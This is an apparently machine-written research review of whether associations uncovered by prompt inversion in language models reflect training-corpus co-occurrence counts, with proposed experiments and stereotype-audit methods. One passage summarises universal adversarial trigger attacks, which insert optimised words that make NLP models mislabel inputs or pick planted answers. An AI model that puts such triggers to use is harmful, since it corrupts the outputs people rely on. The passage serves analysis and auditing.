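| Share of DCLM-Baseline | StereoSet score | CrowS-Pairs score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97% | 56.17% |
| 25% | 61.82% | 57.66% |
| 50% | 61.40% | 58.56% |
| 75% | 63.49% | 58.62% |
| 100% | 61.92% | 59.15% |

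Yahia and colleagues point out that the StereoSet scores rise and fall as the proportion changes. This variation may well be noise, so it does not establish that models do more than reflect the counts in their data. The five scores differ by at most 2.52 points, while the StereoSet scores of the ten smaller models with different seeds differed by 2.94. Each mixture has only one seed, and the confidence intervals overlap. On CrowS-Pairs, the scores of the same five models increase steadily.

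Even if the pattern were real, counts could still explain it. If a model always prefers whichever of two words has co-occurred more often with the subject, each preference can switch at most once as the share of one corpus grows, because the ratio between the two words' counts moves steadily from its value in the first corpus to its value in the second. But some pairs may switch towards the stereotype at one proportion while others switch away from it at another, so the total can still go up and down. A direct test would need co-occurrence counts for each mixture, which Yahia and colleagues did not use in these comparisons.

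### When more co-occurrence stops mattering

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue more directly that models go beyond co-occurrence. They trained small models on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes about what was happening. Every word had two tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. Nothing in the vocabulary connected "book" in a note with "book" in speech, so the models had to learn the connection.

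Wu and colleagues measured it by comparing two contexts that differ in one noun:

gain = log p(spoken "book" | note mentions a book) − log p(spoken "book" | note mentions something else)

The test used 100 common nouns, each in ten sentence templates that were not in the training data, and averaged over the other 99 nouns as the "something else". Like an inversion probe, it keeps the target fixed while changing part of the context, but it does not search for the best context.

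For each noun, Wu and colleagues also counted the 512-token stretches of training text that contained both of its tokens. They then calculated the share of the variation in gain between nouns explained by the logarithm of this count. In transformers, this share rose sharply early in training and then fell, although the average gain kept increasing. The same happened in Mamba-2, a newer architecture, and when they replaced the notes with images. They conclude that co-occurrence cannot fully account for the connection.

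But the explained share could fall even if every connection came from co-occurrence. Suppose a model learns a pair after seeing it 1,000 times, and further examples make no difference. Early in training, only the most frequent pairs have reached that number, so the counts distinguish the nouns the model has learned from those it has not. Later, all the pairs have reached it, and the counts no longer make that distinction. In the meantime, the average gain keeps rising as the model learns the rarer nouns. The thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found for factual relations suggest that learning can work roughly like this.

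Wu and colleagues have better evidence that the model's method differs from looking up counts. They identified attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text, that carried information from the noun in the note to the position just before the spoken word. Disabling these heads, about seven on average, raised the correct word's surprisal (which is higher when the model gives the word a lower probability) from 4.77 to 5.62 late in training. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 4.76. The model therefore finds the relevant noun in its context and uses it, even in unfamiliar sentences. But any table of co-occurrences would also contain the resulting association between a book in the scene and the word "book".

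### One string, several meanings

Raw counts can also fail because they combine different meanings of a word. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) tested whether models could pick out names, foods, places and other entities in Arabic texts and their English translations. Among rare entities, accuracy generally rose with frequency. It was best for entities that appeared roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times in a large web corpus, then dropped for those that appeared more than a million times. The drop was much steeper in Arabic than in English.

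Many of these very frequent entity names are also ordinary Arabic words. "Makloube" is a dish, but the word also means "flipped", so a count of the string overstates how often the dish appears in the model's training data. Among frequent Arab place names, every model that Naous and Xu tested did worse on those with several meanings.

This affects how the models treat different cultures. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B correctly extracted 95.6% of Western place names but only 80.7% of Arab ones. In English, it extracted 99.9% and 98.6%. The small gap in English makes it more likely that much of the difficulty comes from the Arabic words themselves. Someone who compared only the Arabic results with raw frequencies might instead conclude that the model preferred Western places for reasons its data did not explain.

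Counts that separated the meanings might predict the results much better, and the apparent residual would then be a wider regularity in the text. The web corpus is also only a stand-in for the models' training data, which the developers have not released.

Inversion probes face the same problem, since their target is usually a single token, and Naous and Xu found that models had more difficulty with Arab entities that formed a single token. The inverted prompt may reflect whichever meaning is easiest to trigger, as with the story about shingles that made "rash" more likely. Comparing that prompt with a collocation profile dominated by the other meaning would produce a large but uninteresting mismatch.

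### Does ClinicalBERT contradict its corpus?

The strongest claim that a model's associations do not come from its data is about ClinicalBERT, a model for hospital notes. Soetan (2026) concludes in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* that the model's bias arises "predominantly through model-internal amplification rather than training data inheritance". If this were right, probing the model could reveal stereotypes that nobody would find by reading the notes or counting words in them.

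ClinicalBERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black female" and "Hispanic male" into 98 sentences from the notes, and compared the probability of words like "agitated", "refused" and "agreed" with their probability when the description was "White male". For each significant difference, Soetan checked whether the word was more or less frequent in the notes of patients from the described group than in those of White patients. In 21 of 32 cases, the model's difference and the corpus difference had opposite signs.

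Finding that the signs disagree in 21 of 32 cases does not clearly show that the model tends to reverse its corpus. If the signs were unrelated, they would disagree about half the time. Flipping a coin 32 times gives 21 or more heads with a probability of 0.055, and a result at least this uneven in either direction with a probability of 0.11. The result is therefore also compatible with model differences that are unrelated to these particular counts.

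Even this calculation is too generous, because it treats the 32 cases as independent. They all share a reference group, and many share sentences and target words. "Requested", "agreed" and "declined" each appear once for Black men and once for Black women, while Soetan quotes corpus frequencies for Black patients as a whole. The number of significant differences is also unclear, because Soetan reports 17 when describing the correction for multiple tests and 32 when comparing the model with the corpus.

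The signs disagreed in 12 of 15 cases for Black patients, compared with 9 of 17, or about half, for all other patients together. Coin flips would give at least 12 disagreements in 15 cases with a probability of 0.018, but Black patients are one of several subgroups that Soetan could have singled out, and their cases overlap in the same way.

Comparing only the signs of differences ignores their size. "Agitated" appears 4.62 times per 10,000 tokens in the notes of Black patients and 4.38 times in those of White patients, which Soetan describes as approximately equal. The model gave the word a lower probability for Black patients, so the method counts this as a contradiction. A model that made a real corpus difference ten times as large would have the same sign as the corpus, so the method would count it as reflecting the corpus. The method therefore cannot detect amplification in the usual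 sense.

More basically, the corpus figures do not measure what the model could have learned. "Refused" appears 15.38 times per 10,000 tokens in the notes of Black patients, about twice as often as in the notes of White patients, yet the model gave it a lower probability after "Black female" than after "White male". Soetan sorted the notes by the race listed in each patient's hospital record, which is in a separate table. The model trained only on the notes, and a note about a Black patient may never mention race. The model could learn to connect "Black" with "refused" only from text that contains both words.

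ClinicalBERT was also trained on general English text. Its developers started with BERT, which had already been trained on that text, and trained it further on the hospital notes. An association that contradicts the notes could be left over from the earlier text. To test Soetan's conclusion, a researcher would need to count how often words like "refused" appear near "Black" and "White" in both the notes and BERT's original training text.

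## Which tests would show that an inversion found something learned?

A prompt search can succeed on a network that has learned nothing, so success alone does not show that a model learned an association. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, give the clearest warning. They tested BERT, which predicts a hidden word in a text, on facts about 41 relations, such as where a person was born or which company makes a product. With prompts written by people, BERT answered correctly 31.1% of the time. AutoPrompt, which searched for five extra tokens for each relation, raised this to 42.2%. Zhong and colleagues' own method, OptiPrompt, which searched for continuous vectors instead of real tokens, raised it to 48.6%.

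BERT seemed to have learned more facts than the earlier prompts had revealed, but both methods had tuned their prompts on up to 1,000 example facts per relation. These examples did not overlap with the test facts, but they followed the same patterns. A rule that always guessed the most common answer among the examples (the class prior) scored 17.3% without any language model. A naive Bayes classifier, which also used the words in the subject's name, scored 24.6%. It learned, for example, that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

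### Prompts that work on random networks

To find out whether prompts could exploit these patterns, Zhong and colleagues ran the same searches on networks with BERT's architecture but random weights. On a smaller version of the test, OptiPrompt scored 50.8% with the trained model and 19.9% with the random one, while AutoPrompt scored 44.6% and 0.0%. When only the embeddings were random, AutoPrompt averaged about 4% over the 41 relations and OptiPrompt about 20%. Most of the correct answers came from prompts that made the network give a relation's most common answer.

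Zhong and colleagues then separated the facts that a model could learn from the examples alone from those it could not. AutoPrompt beat the human-written prompts by 26.7 percentage points on the first group but by only 2.4 on the second. OptiPrompt beat them by 8.7 points on the second group, so it probably did draw more facts out of BERT, but far fewer than its overall score suggests.

An inversion probe for a single target has no example facts to pick up patterns from. Its score is a probability instead of a percentage of correct answers, so the 17.3% and 24.6% have no direct equivalent. It still needs a control, because even a random network gives the target a higher probability after some prompts than after others, so the search will always return a prompt.

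Some of AutoPrompt's results are also close to inversions. For six relations, it found a prompt that made the trained BERT give the most common answer more than 95% of the time, whatever the subject. The prompt that produced "midfielder" ended in "defensive", the one for "piano" ended in "electric", and the one for "politician" ended in "musician turned". Each ending forms a familiar phrase with its answer, so counts of adjacent words might explain part of the effect, though Zhong and colleagues say it is often unclear why such prompts work.

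### Choosing a random model

Later studies used random networks as controls for other methods, with mixed results. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tuned a continuous prompt to make GPT-2 name a word's part of speech. The prompt reached 94.28% accuracy on the trained model but 13.14% on a random one, barely above the 12.58% for always guessing the most common answer. A classifier that used the random network's internal activity reached 47.89%, so the prompt contributed much less by itself than the classifier did.

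They also tried a control that assigned each word a random part of speech. The tuned prompt learned 74.48% of these labels on the trained model but only 7.66% on the random one, so success on a meaningless task depended on the trained model too. Inverting a meaningless target on a trained model therefore would not replace inverting a real target on a random model.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of them. A language model described what each feature responded to, and its descriptions often scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. Unlike features from the trained networks, those from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens. *The Signs Were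 Always There* (2026) reports a clearer separation with another method of finding features. Three random models scored 0.60 to 0.68, and their trained versions scored 0.76 to 0.84. Researchers need to check that a measure can distinguish trained from random networks before relying on it, even when the measure is their own impression that an inverted prompt makes sense.

The choice of random network also affects how hard the test is. Heap and colleagues used the weights from before training and random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Before training, a model usually gives all tokens similar probabilities, so a search on it can gain little, and almost any result from the trained model will look impressive by comparison. Random weights matched to the trained ones are probably a harder test.

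Another of their versions kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else. Using it as the only control for inversion would be risky, because embeddings already contain learned similarities between words. In a model that uses the same vectors for input and output, such as GPT-2, a prompt ending in a word similar to the target might raise the target's probability even with random weights in between. A learned association could then turn up in the control and be mistaken for an accident.

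A method that can adjust more of its input or parameters can produce more of the result itself. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports that training only the embeddings of a random network enabled it to do arithmetic and write grammatical, though mostly nonsensical, text. OptiPrompt's success on random networks, where AutoPrompt failed, fits this pattern. An inversion probe that searches continuous vectors therefore needs the random-network control even more than one that swaps real tokens.

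### Optimised words compared with counts

The closest published comparisons between optimised inputs and PMI involve text classifiers and question-answering models. *MINIMAL* (2021) searched for the input that a classifier most strongly assigns to a class. For positive film reviews, the search returned words like "energizes" and "captivating", and for negative ones "spiritless" and "ill-conceived". On three datasets, the words' PMI with their class in the training data averaged between the 68th and 82nd percentile. Random words would average about the 50th, so the search did favour words with higher PMI. But the study did not run the search on a random classifier or on the training-data counts themselves, so it can't show why many of the words ranked lower.

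*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) also tested whether high-PMI words could replace optimised ones. In one task, a model had to decide whether a second sentence followed from a first, contradicted it or did neither. The search found that adding "nobody" to the second sentence made the model predict a contradiction, and "nobody" also had the highest PMI with that label. Other high-PMI words worked too, so counting could have replaced the search in this task. Adding "tv", for example, cut the model's accuracy on sentences that did follow from about 89% to 1.45%.

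In a reading task, words chosen by counting did much worse. The search looked for words that would make a model choose a planted answer to any question of a given type. "Because" had the highest PMI before answers to "why" questions, as expected. But the optimised words for "who" questions included "how", even though it never appeared just before their answers in the data. Wallace and colleagues made 20 sets of high-PMI words for each question type, and even the best set worked only slightly better than planting the answer alone. They concluded that simple associations between words could not fully explain the optimised inputs.

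The second comparison was uneven because the search could improve its words step by step, while the count-based method used only 20 random draws. Some high-PMI combination that wasn't drawn might have worked much better. A fair test would run the same search over high-PMI combinations.

### The direct experiment

No published study appears to have done this for next-token inversion, but the models and data exist. The experiment would go like this:

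1. **Choose a model and targets.** Pythia-410M is a good candidate because its training text is public and *PolyPythias* includes ten training runs of that size, with different starting weights and data orders. A hundred single-token targets could include both words of interest to auditors and ordinary words. The researcher should fix the targets and search settings in advance.
2. **Choose a search that needs no gradients.** N-gram models have none, so GCG would not work on them. The search could start from ten random tokens, try random replacements and keep those that lower the loss. Each search would test 12,800 prompts, as many as the GCG run described earlier, with 50 starting points per target. Every model would get the same starting points and the same vocabulary, without the target, its variants or under-trained tokens.
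3. **Run the search on different models.** These are the trained model, an n-gram model of the same corpus, a random model and the nine runs with other seeds. A further model, retrained on an edited corpus, comes later because the first results determine what to edit.
4. **Measure each word's effect.** For a word w and target t, the gain is the average of log₂ p(t | prompt with w) − log₂ p(t | same prompt with another word of similar frequency). The average should cover many prompts. It should also include words that the search rejected, since the winners alone would give a distorted picture.
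5. **Regress the gains on counts.** The regression predicts each gain from the word's PMI with the target and its frequency. What it fails to predict is the residual association.
6. **Retrain and test again.** For words with large residuals, the researcher removes their co-occurrences with the target from the corpus and retrains with the same seed.
7. **Use fresh natural sentences.** The final test compares the word with a control word that has a similar frequency and PMI with the target.

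Random search may be good enough for step 2. *Strings from the Library of Babel* (2023) reports that prompts made of random vocabulary items did about 10% better than human-written ones on a set of tasks, and that using information about the task added less than 1%. Raising the probability of a particular token may be harder, so the researcher should also run GCG on the trained model and check that it does not find much stronger prompts than random search does.

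The regression should include word frequency because Melamed and colleagues found that optimised prompts favour rare tokens. Otherwise, a general preference for rare words could look like an association with each target. The regression should also allow each target its own average, and use one half of the targets to predict the other. This regression extends the partial correlation that Yahia and colleagues used for stereotypes.

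The table shows what the three levels of association predict.

| Comparison | (a) Pair counts | (b) Wider regularities | (c) Training effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram model | Finds the association | Misses it with short sequences, may find it with richer counts | Misses it |
| Random model | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it |
| Other seeds | Find it | Usually find it | Miss it if it comes from the seed, find it if it comes from the architecture or training procedure |
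| Regression on PMI and frequency | Small residual | Large residual | Large residual |
| Model retrained without the co-occurrences | Association mostly disappears | Association mostly remains | Association may remain with the same seed |
| Natural sentences with a matched control word | Little difference | Clear difference | Clear difference |

An accident of the search should be no larger than what the search finds on random models, and it should disappear in natural sentences.

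*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) shows the pattern in column (b), though without inversion. It concerns phrases such as "a beautiful five days", where an adjective separates "a" from a number. N-gram models that used two or four words never picked the correct phrase over its scrambled versions, although guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. A small transformer learned to pick the correct phrase even after the researchers removed all 2,448 examples they had found in its training text, presumably by generalising from related phrases.

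Other results from the same experiment can separate the two kinds of training effect. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained a transformer and two other architectures on the same text in the same order, with six seeds each. After the first 80 steps, the models' word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more, even across architectures. If an association appears under all three architectures, the text is a more likely source than the transformer design. But these models had fewer than 170 million parameters and trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

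### Testing the result in natural sentences

Natural sentences are necessary because a model may respond to an optimised input in an unusual way. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) found that an image classifier processed optimised images differently from photographs. If an optimised image of a cat showed what the network looks for in cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats. Kervadec and colleagues found low overlap between human-written and AutoPrompt prompts, which suggests that language models need the same check.

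Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, developed a way to write suitable sentences. For each word w, they calculated

δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he")

from counts within ten-word windows of the Pile. They had ChatGPT write sentences around words with a δ close to zero, then removed any sentence that contained a word with a strong link to either pronoun. One of the remaining sentences was "We appreciate that he's here", which makes equal sense with "she". They called a model neutral on a sentence if it made neither version more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. The 28 models they tested were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the sentences.

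This looks like a large residual association, but word frequency could explain some of it, because the more common of two outputs tends to be more probable in the same context. If "he" were twice as common as "she" in the corpus, a model that reproduced the counts perfectly would give "he" twice the probability of "she" after a word with a δ of zero. Belem and colleagues would not count that model as neutral. Step 7 avoids this by keeping the target fixed and changing another word in the sentence.

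Suppose the target is " nurse" and the word is "hospital". A test could compare the sentence "At the hospital, she spoke to the" with one that replaces "hospital" with a word that has similar counts. The test should use many such pairs, all absent from the training text, and include some sentences that make the word irrelevant to the target. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar check for factual probes. It compares an answer's probability under the correct relation with its probability under a wrong one, since two names that often occur together may raise each other's probability under both.

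### One target worked through

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the searches for " nurse" return prompts containing "registered", "sickbay", "punctual" and "Moore". Suppose also that the regression over the other targets gives

predicted gain = 0.4 + 0.6 × PMI − 0.2 × log₁₀(occurrences per million words).

For "registered", with a PMI of 8.6 and 200 occurrences per million words, this is 0.4 + 5.16 − 0.46 = 5.1 bits. The table gives the results for all four words, with gains in bits.

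| Word | PMI | Occurrences per million | Predicted gain | Measured gain | Average gain in nine other seeds | Gain after retraining | Difference from control word in natural sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| registered | 8.6 | 200 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| sickbay | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| punctual | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Moore | 0.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

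A result is **registered** if the inversion has found an ordinary collocation. In that case, the counts predict almost the entire gain, removing the co-occurrences eliminates most of it, and the search on the n-gram model also returns the word.

The residual for "sickbay" is 2.0 bits. Other seeds produce a similar gain, and most of it remains after retraining. "Sickbay" rarely appears near "nurse", but it appears in the same contexts as "hospital", which often appears near "nurse". If a similarity-based model like the one Dagan and colleagues developed also predicts a gain of about 3 bits, the association reflects a wider regularity in the text.

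The residual for **punctual** is almost as large, at 1.8 bits, and the effect appears in natural sentences. But the average gain in the other nine models is only 0.3 bits. The association is real in this model, but a different random seed would probably not have produced it. An auditor could report it as a fact about this model but not about the training text.

"Moore" is probably a filler that could have been another surname. Its gain of 0.7 bits is no larger than the search can produce without any learning, since the search finds words with gains of up to 0.9 bits on the random models. The effect also disappears in natural sentences.

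The residual alone would not distinguish "sickbay" from "punctual". With about 50,000 candidate words per target, some residuals would also be large by chance, so the words should be chosen without using the natural sentences.

### Getting the counts right

A weak n-gram baseline makes the residual look larger than it is. The best available n-gram model may be *Infini-gram* (2024), which can count sequences of any length in 5 trillion tokens of text within milliseconds. To predict the next token, it finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the corpus and counts what follows it there. Its predictions are correct for 47% of tokens in ordinary text.

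This strength would largely disappear on inverted prompts. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that most adjacent token pairs in these prompts never occur in the Pile, so the longest matching ending would often be only the last token. The n-gram model would then ignore the rest of the prompt, and all the key tokens would seem to reflect more than the corpus counts. The model therefore needs to be combined with word similarity and PMI from wider windows.

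Michaelov and colleagues predicted the probabilities that models give to words in natural sentences by combining three similar measures: a word's frequency, its probability after the previous four words, and the similarity between its vector and those of the words before it. Together, these explained 86% to 98% of the variation at their peak, early in training, and always at least half after the first training steps. Anyone who reports a residual for inversion should show that it remains after adding predictors like these.

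Using the wrong corpus, or only part of the right one, can have the same effect. When Michaelov and colleagues replaced counts from a model's own training corpus with counts from a different one, the overall fit barely changed. This suggests that the choice of corpus matters little on average, but an inversion concerns particular word pairs, which may be rare. Yahia and colleagues' sample covered only about 7% of Pythia's training text. If two words occur together in ten documents, a random sample of that size has a 48% chance (0.93¹⁰) of including none of them. For any pair with a large residual, the researcher should count co-occurrences in the full corpus, including those with other spellings.

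### When many prompts work equally well

Many prompts may work almost equally well, so inverting the trained model and the n-gram model could produce different words even if both had learned the same associations. Comparing one inverted prompt from each model would exaggerate the difference between them.

A better method is to score each model's prompts on all the other models, as Melamed and colleagues did to test whether prompts transferred. If the n-gram model gives " nurse" a high probability after the trained model's prompts, it contains the association even though the search on that model returned other words. The 50 starting points also help because they show how often a word appears, not just whether it appears.

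The researcher should also try prompts restricted to the words with the highest PMI, optimized with the same search budget as the unrestricted prompts. If they raise the target's probability in the trained model as much as the unrestricted prompts do, inversion has added little beyond the co-occurrence counts. Unlike the 20 random draws in the reading task, this test would give the count-based prompts as much search as the inverted ones.

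### The cost of retraining

Most of the experiment takes little compute. Testing 100 targets from 50 starting points each, with 12,800 prompts per starting point, requires 64 million prompts, or 640 million tokens, per model. Pythia was trained on several hundred times as many tokens. Retraining takes the most compute, but only associations with a large residual need it.

Partial retraining can take less compute than full retraining. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) swapped gendered pronouns in the last 7% or 21% of the training data, and the models' measured gender bias fell. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) edited one section of the data and retrained OLMo 2 models from saved checkpoints. Swapping pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions also reduced bias in those models.

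They also tried to stop the models from learning facts. For each fact, they replaced the documents in that section that mentioned both its subject and its object, such as "France" and "Paris". Accuracy fell but remained 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the score for guessing the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned either one, the models did not learn the facts at all, but this meant replacing 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents.

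The accuracy that remained after the smaller edit could have come from wider regularities. It could also have come from pair counts, because the models had already trained on earlier text that still contained the co-occurrences. To tell which, a researcher has to train a model from scratch on text with the co-occurrences removed.

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) reduced the compute that full retraining needs per experiment by combining ten experiments in a single run. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the 210 billion training tokens. The run reproduced the findings of five earlier studies, and a separate test found almost no interaction between the experiments. An inversion study could similarly remove dozens of unrelated associations in one run and use the associations it left alone as controls. Related targets, such as " nurse" and " doctor", should go in separate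 runs because removing one association might affect the other.

The timing of the measurement also matters. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes pairs of training runs with the same seed that differed in one 194-token passage. The passage's effect had faded by the end of training, so its size depended heavily on when it was measured. An association that recurs throughout the corpus should last longer, and comparing several checkpoints would show whether it does.

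Even training with the same seed does not guarantee the same model. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results from repeated runs on identical data, which they attribute to splitting the work across graphics cards. They therefore repeated their experiments on facts five times and left the data unedited in some of the runs. An inversion study also needs repeated runs on unedited data, or ordinary variation between runs could look like an effect of removing the association.

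## What can an inversion result support in an audit of stereotypes or values?

Suppose an auditor inverts the token " Ruritanians", the name of an invented nationality. The search returns a ten-token prompt that includes "lazy", "ungrateful" and some stray brackets. Given this prompt, the model assigns " Ruritanians" a probability of 90%. The auditor could make at least five claims based on this result, and each needs its own evidence.

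| Claim | Evidence needed besides the inverted prompt |
|---|---|
| 1. The corpus contains the association | Counts of "lazy" near "Ruritanians" in the training text, and a reading of the passages |
| 2. The model reproduces it | Natural sentences, with control words and the opposite trait |
| 3. The model strengthens it | The model's probabilities and the corpus frequencies for the same kind of sentence |
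| 4. It shapes answers to ordinary users | The released model's answers to realistic requests |
| 5. The model "values" it | Consistent judgements and choices across different kinds of question |

A later claim can hold without an earlier one. For example, if the association came from the random seed, the model would reproduce it even though the corpus did not contain it.

Counting is not quite enough to support the first claim, because a count of "lazy" near "Ruritanians" includes articles that condemn the stereotype as well as those that repeat it. Rumbelow and Watkins made this kind of claim when they drew a conclusion about the internet from the " girl" prompts.

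### The direction of the association

A probe of " Ruritanians" measures how likely the name is after "lazy", or p(group | trait). A stereotype usually concerns p(trait | group), how likely someone is to be called lazy given that they are Ruritanian. These probabilities can differ greatly, as in this invented corpus with two nationalities.

| Nationality | Mentions | Mentions with "lazy" | Probability of "lazy" given the group | Probability of the group given "lazy" |
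|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruritanians | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 95% |
| Sylvanians | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 5% |

In this corpus, the word "lazy" describes Sylvanians five times as often per mention as Ruritanians. Ruritanians still have a probability of 95% in the last column, but only because they make up 99% of all mentions. The word "lazy" lowers the probability that a mention is of a Ruritanian from 99% to 95%.

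Dividing by the base rate removes this effect:

lift = p(trait | group) / p(trait) = p(group | trait) / p(group)

The lift is 0.96 for Ruritanians and 4.8 for Sylvanians in either direction, and its base-2 logarithm is the PMI. An auditor should therefore report both the target's probability given the prompt and how that compares with its usual probability.

Even after this correction, a trained model's probabilities in the two directions can disagree, because learning to predict a name from a trait does not guarantee that the model learns to predict the trait from the name. The auditor has to measure both. A probe can measure p(trait | group) if " lazy" is the target and the search fills in only the nationality in a fixed sentence. But there are only a few hundred nationalities, so the auditor could try them all instead.

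Li and colleagues' investigator models would not solve the problem, because they favour common prompts. If the target model matched these counts, an investigator looking for prompts that lead to " lazy" would produce prompts about Ruritanians 95% of the time.

### Testing the opposite trait

Control runs can rule out an accident of the search, but a test in natural sentences can still mislead if it uses only one trait. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) give an example from Llama 3.1 8B in *The Missing Minimal Pair*. The average log probability per token of "are good at math" was −3.15 after "Boys" and −2.82 after "Girls", which suggests that the model associates girls with being good at math. But "are bad at math" also scored higher after "Girls" (−2.78) than after "Boys" (−3.26), which suggests the opposite. Across nine models and four languages, 17% to 30% of the stereotypes they tested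 produced contradictions like this.

Their solution is to subtract one comparison from the other:

(−3.15 + 2.82) − (−3.26 + 2.78) = 0.15

The positive result links boys with "good", but only weakly. To compare strengths across models, Stepanova and colleagues convert the same scores into mutual information, which measures how much knowing the group tells us about the trait. If x and y are a group's scores for "good" and "bad", its probability of "good" in a choice between the two is

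q = exp(x) / (exp(x) + exp(y)).

This is 0.527 for boys and 0.490 for girls. If p is the average of the two, the mutual information is the average over the groups of

q log₂ (q / p) + (1 − q) log₂ [(1 − q) / (1 − p)],

or about 0.001 bits out of a possible 1. An auditor who tested only "good at math" would have reported a preference for girls in a model that barely distinguishes the two groups.

The auditor in the invented case should therefore replace "lazy" with "hardworking". If " Ruritanians" is just as likely, the model probably links the name with talk of national character in general. The auditor should also test several wordings. When Stepanova and colleagues split the paraphrases of each stereotype into random halves, the two halves gave only moderately similar rankings of the stereotypes by strength, with an average correlation of 0.62.

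Artificial sentences can be good enough for auditing stereotypes or values if researchers check them against natural ones. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) made this check before an audit with 1.9 billion data points, and report that their synthetic text reliably reproduced the bias patterns found in natural text. Inverted prompts are much further from natural text, so this finding doesn't show that they would reproduce those patterns too.

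### Has the model strengthened the association?

Claims of strengthening often compare things that do not match. The clearest demonstration comes from image generation. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the share of women in images from Stable Diffusion with the share in its training images, for 62 occupations. If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images, their measure is

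amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images but 10% of those in the generated ones, an amplification of 15 points. But many training captions stated the person's gender, particularly when it was unusual for the job. Captions identified 68% of female mechanics as women, but only 30% of male mechanics as men. The prompts never mentioned gender, and when the training images of engineers were limited to those whose captions didn't mention it either, 10% showed women, so the amplification disappeared.

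Average amplification across all the occupations fell from 12.57 points to 8.66 when Seshadri and colleagues left out captions that stated a gender, and to 4.35 when they also chose the captions most similar to the prompts. Most of the original figure came from the mismatch between captions and prompts, though some amplification may remain.

For ordinary text, the auditor could compare the model's probability of "lazy" after "Ruritanians are" with how often "lazy" follows those words in the corpus. The auditor can't do this for the inverted prompt, because it almost certainly never occurs in the corpus.

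A system can also strengthen an association that its model has learned accurately. Suppose "lazy" follows "Ruritanians are" 12% of the time in the corpus, and no other word is as common. An accurate model would give "lazy" a probability of 12%, but a system that always picks the most likely token would write "lazy" every time. Retraining the model on the same text would not help, so the fix would be to change how the system picks tokens.

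### From odd prompts to ordinary answers

How often a model produces a token in use depends on what its users write:

p(target in use) = Σₓ p(x) p(target | x),

where p(x) is the share of users' inputs that are exactly x. This first factor is the prior that a bare search leaves out.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) shows how to put it back. Wu and Hilton searched for inputs that made small transformers produce a rare token, then weighted each input by p(x) / q(x), where q(x) is the probability that the search proposes x. Suppose the search always returned the Ruritanian prompt, so that q is 1, and users were as likely to write it as any other ten-token string. Its weight would be about 10⁻⁴⁷, and the 90% would add almost nothing to the estimate for ordinary users.

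The word "lazy" is common, though, and may also raise the probability of " Ruritanians" in ordinary sentences. An inverted prompt can therefore suggest what to test, but the auditor has to run that test on realistic inputs.

A failed search doesn't show that users are safe from the association either. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that for the rarest targets, methods like those of Wu and Hilton often find no input that produces the target and so estimate its probability as zero. The targets in these experiments had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, so such inputs did exist.

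Auditors can instead start from realistic requests and extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each request in a sample was to produce an unwanted behaviour. The highest probability grew predictably with the number of requests, so they could make forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

Short tests of word probabilities are a poor substitute for realistic tasks. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three short tests, including the probability of male and female words after phrases like "accountant is", with three tasks in which seven models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for English learners. The model that looked least biased on the short tests was the least biased on the writing tasks only as often as chance would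 predict. Results on the three writing tasks were largely uncorrelated with one another, so even a realistic test's results may apply only to its own task.

The auditor also needs to test the version of the model that people use. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, 2026), each stage of OLMo 3's post-training further raised the odds that it made a character female when the prompt left gender open.

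### Stereotypes in ordinary stories

The largest search for stereotypes in ordinary text is probably *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026). Each prompt asked for a short story, set the scene and fixed one fact about the main character, such as religion or income. Each of 23 models wrote 2,844 stories in each of ten languages, one for every combination of 79 such facts and 36 scenes. Three language models extracted the character's other attributes from each story. Le Jeune and colleagues kept an association if it was statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2.

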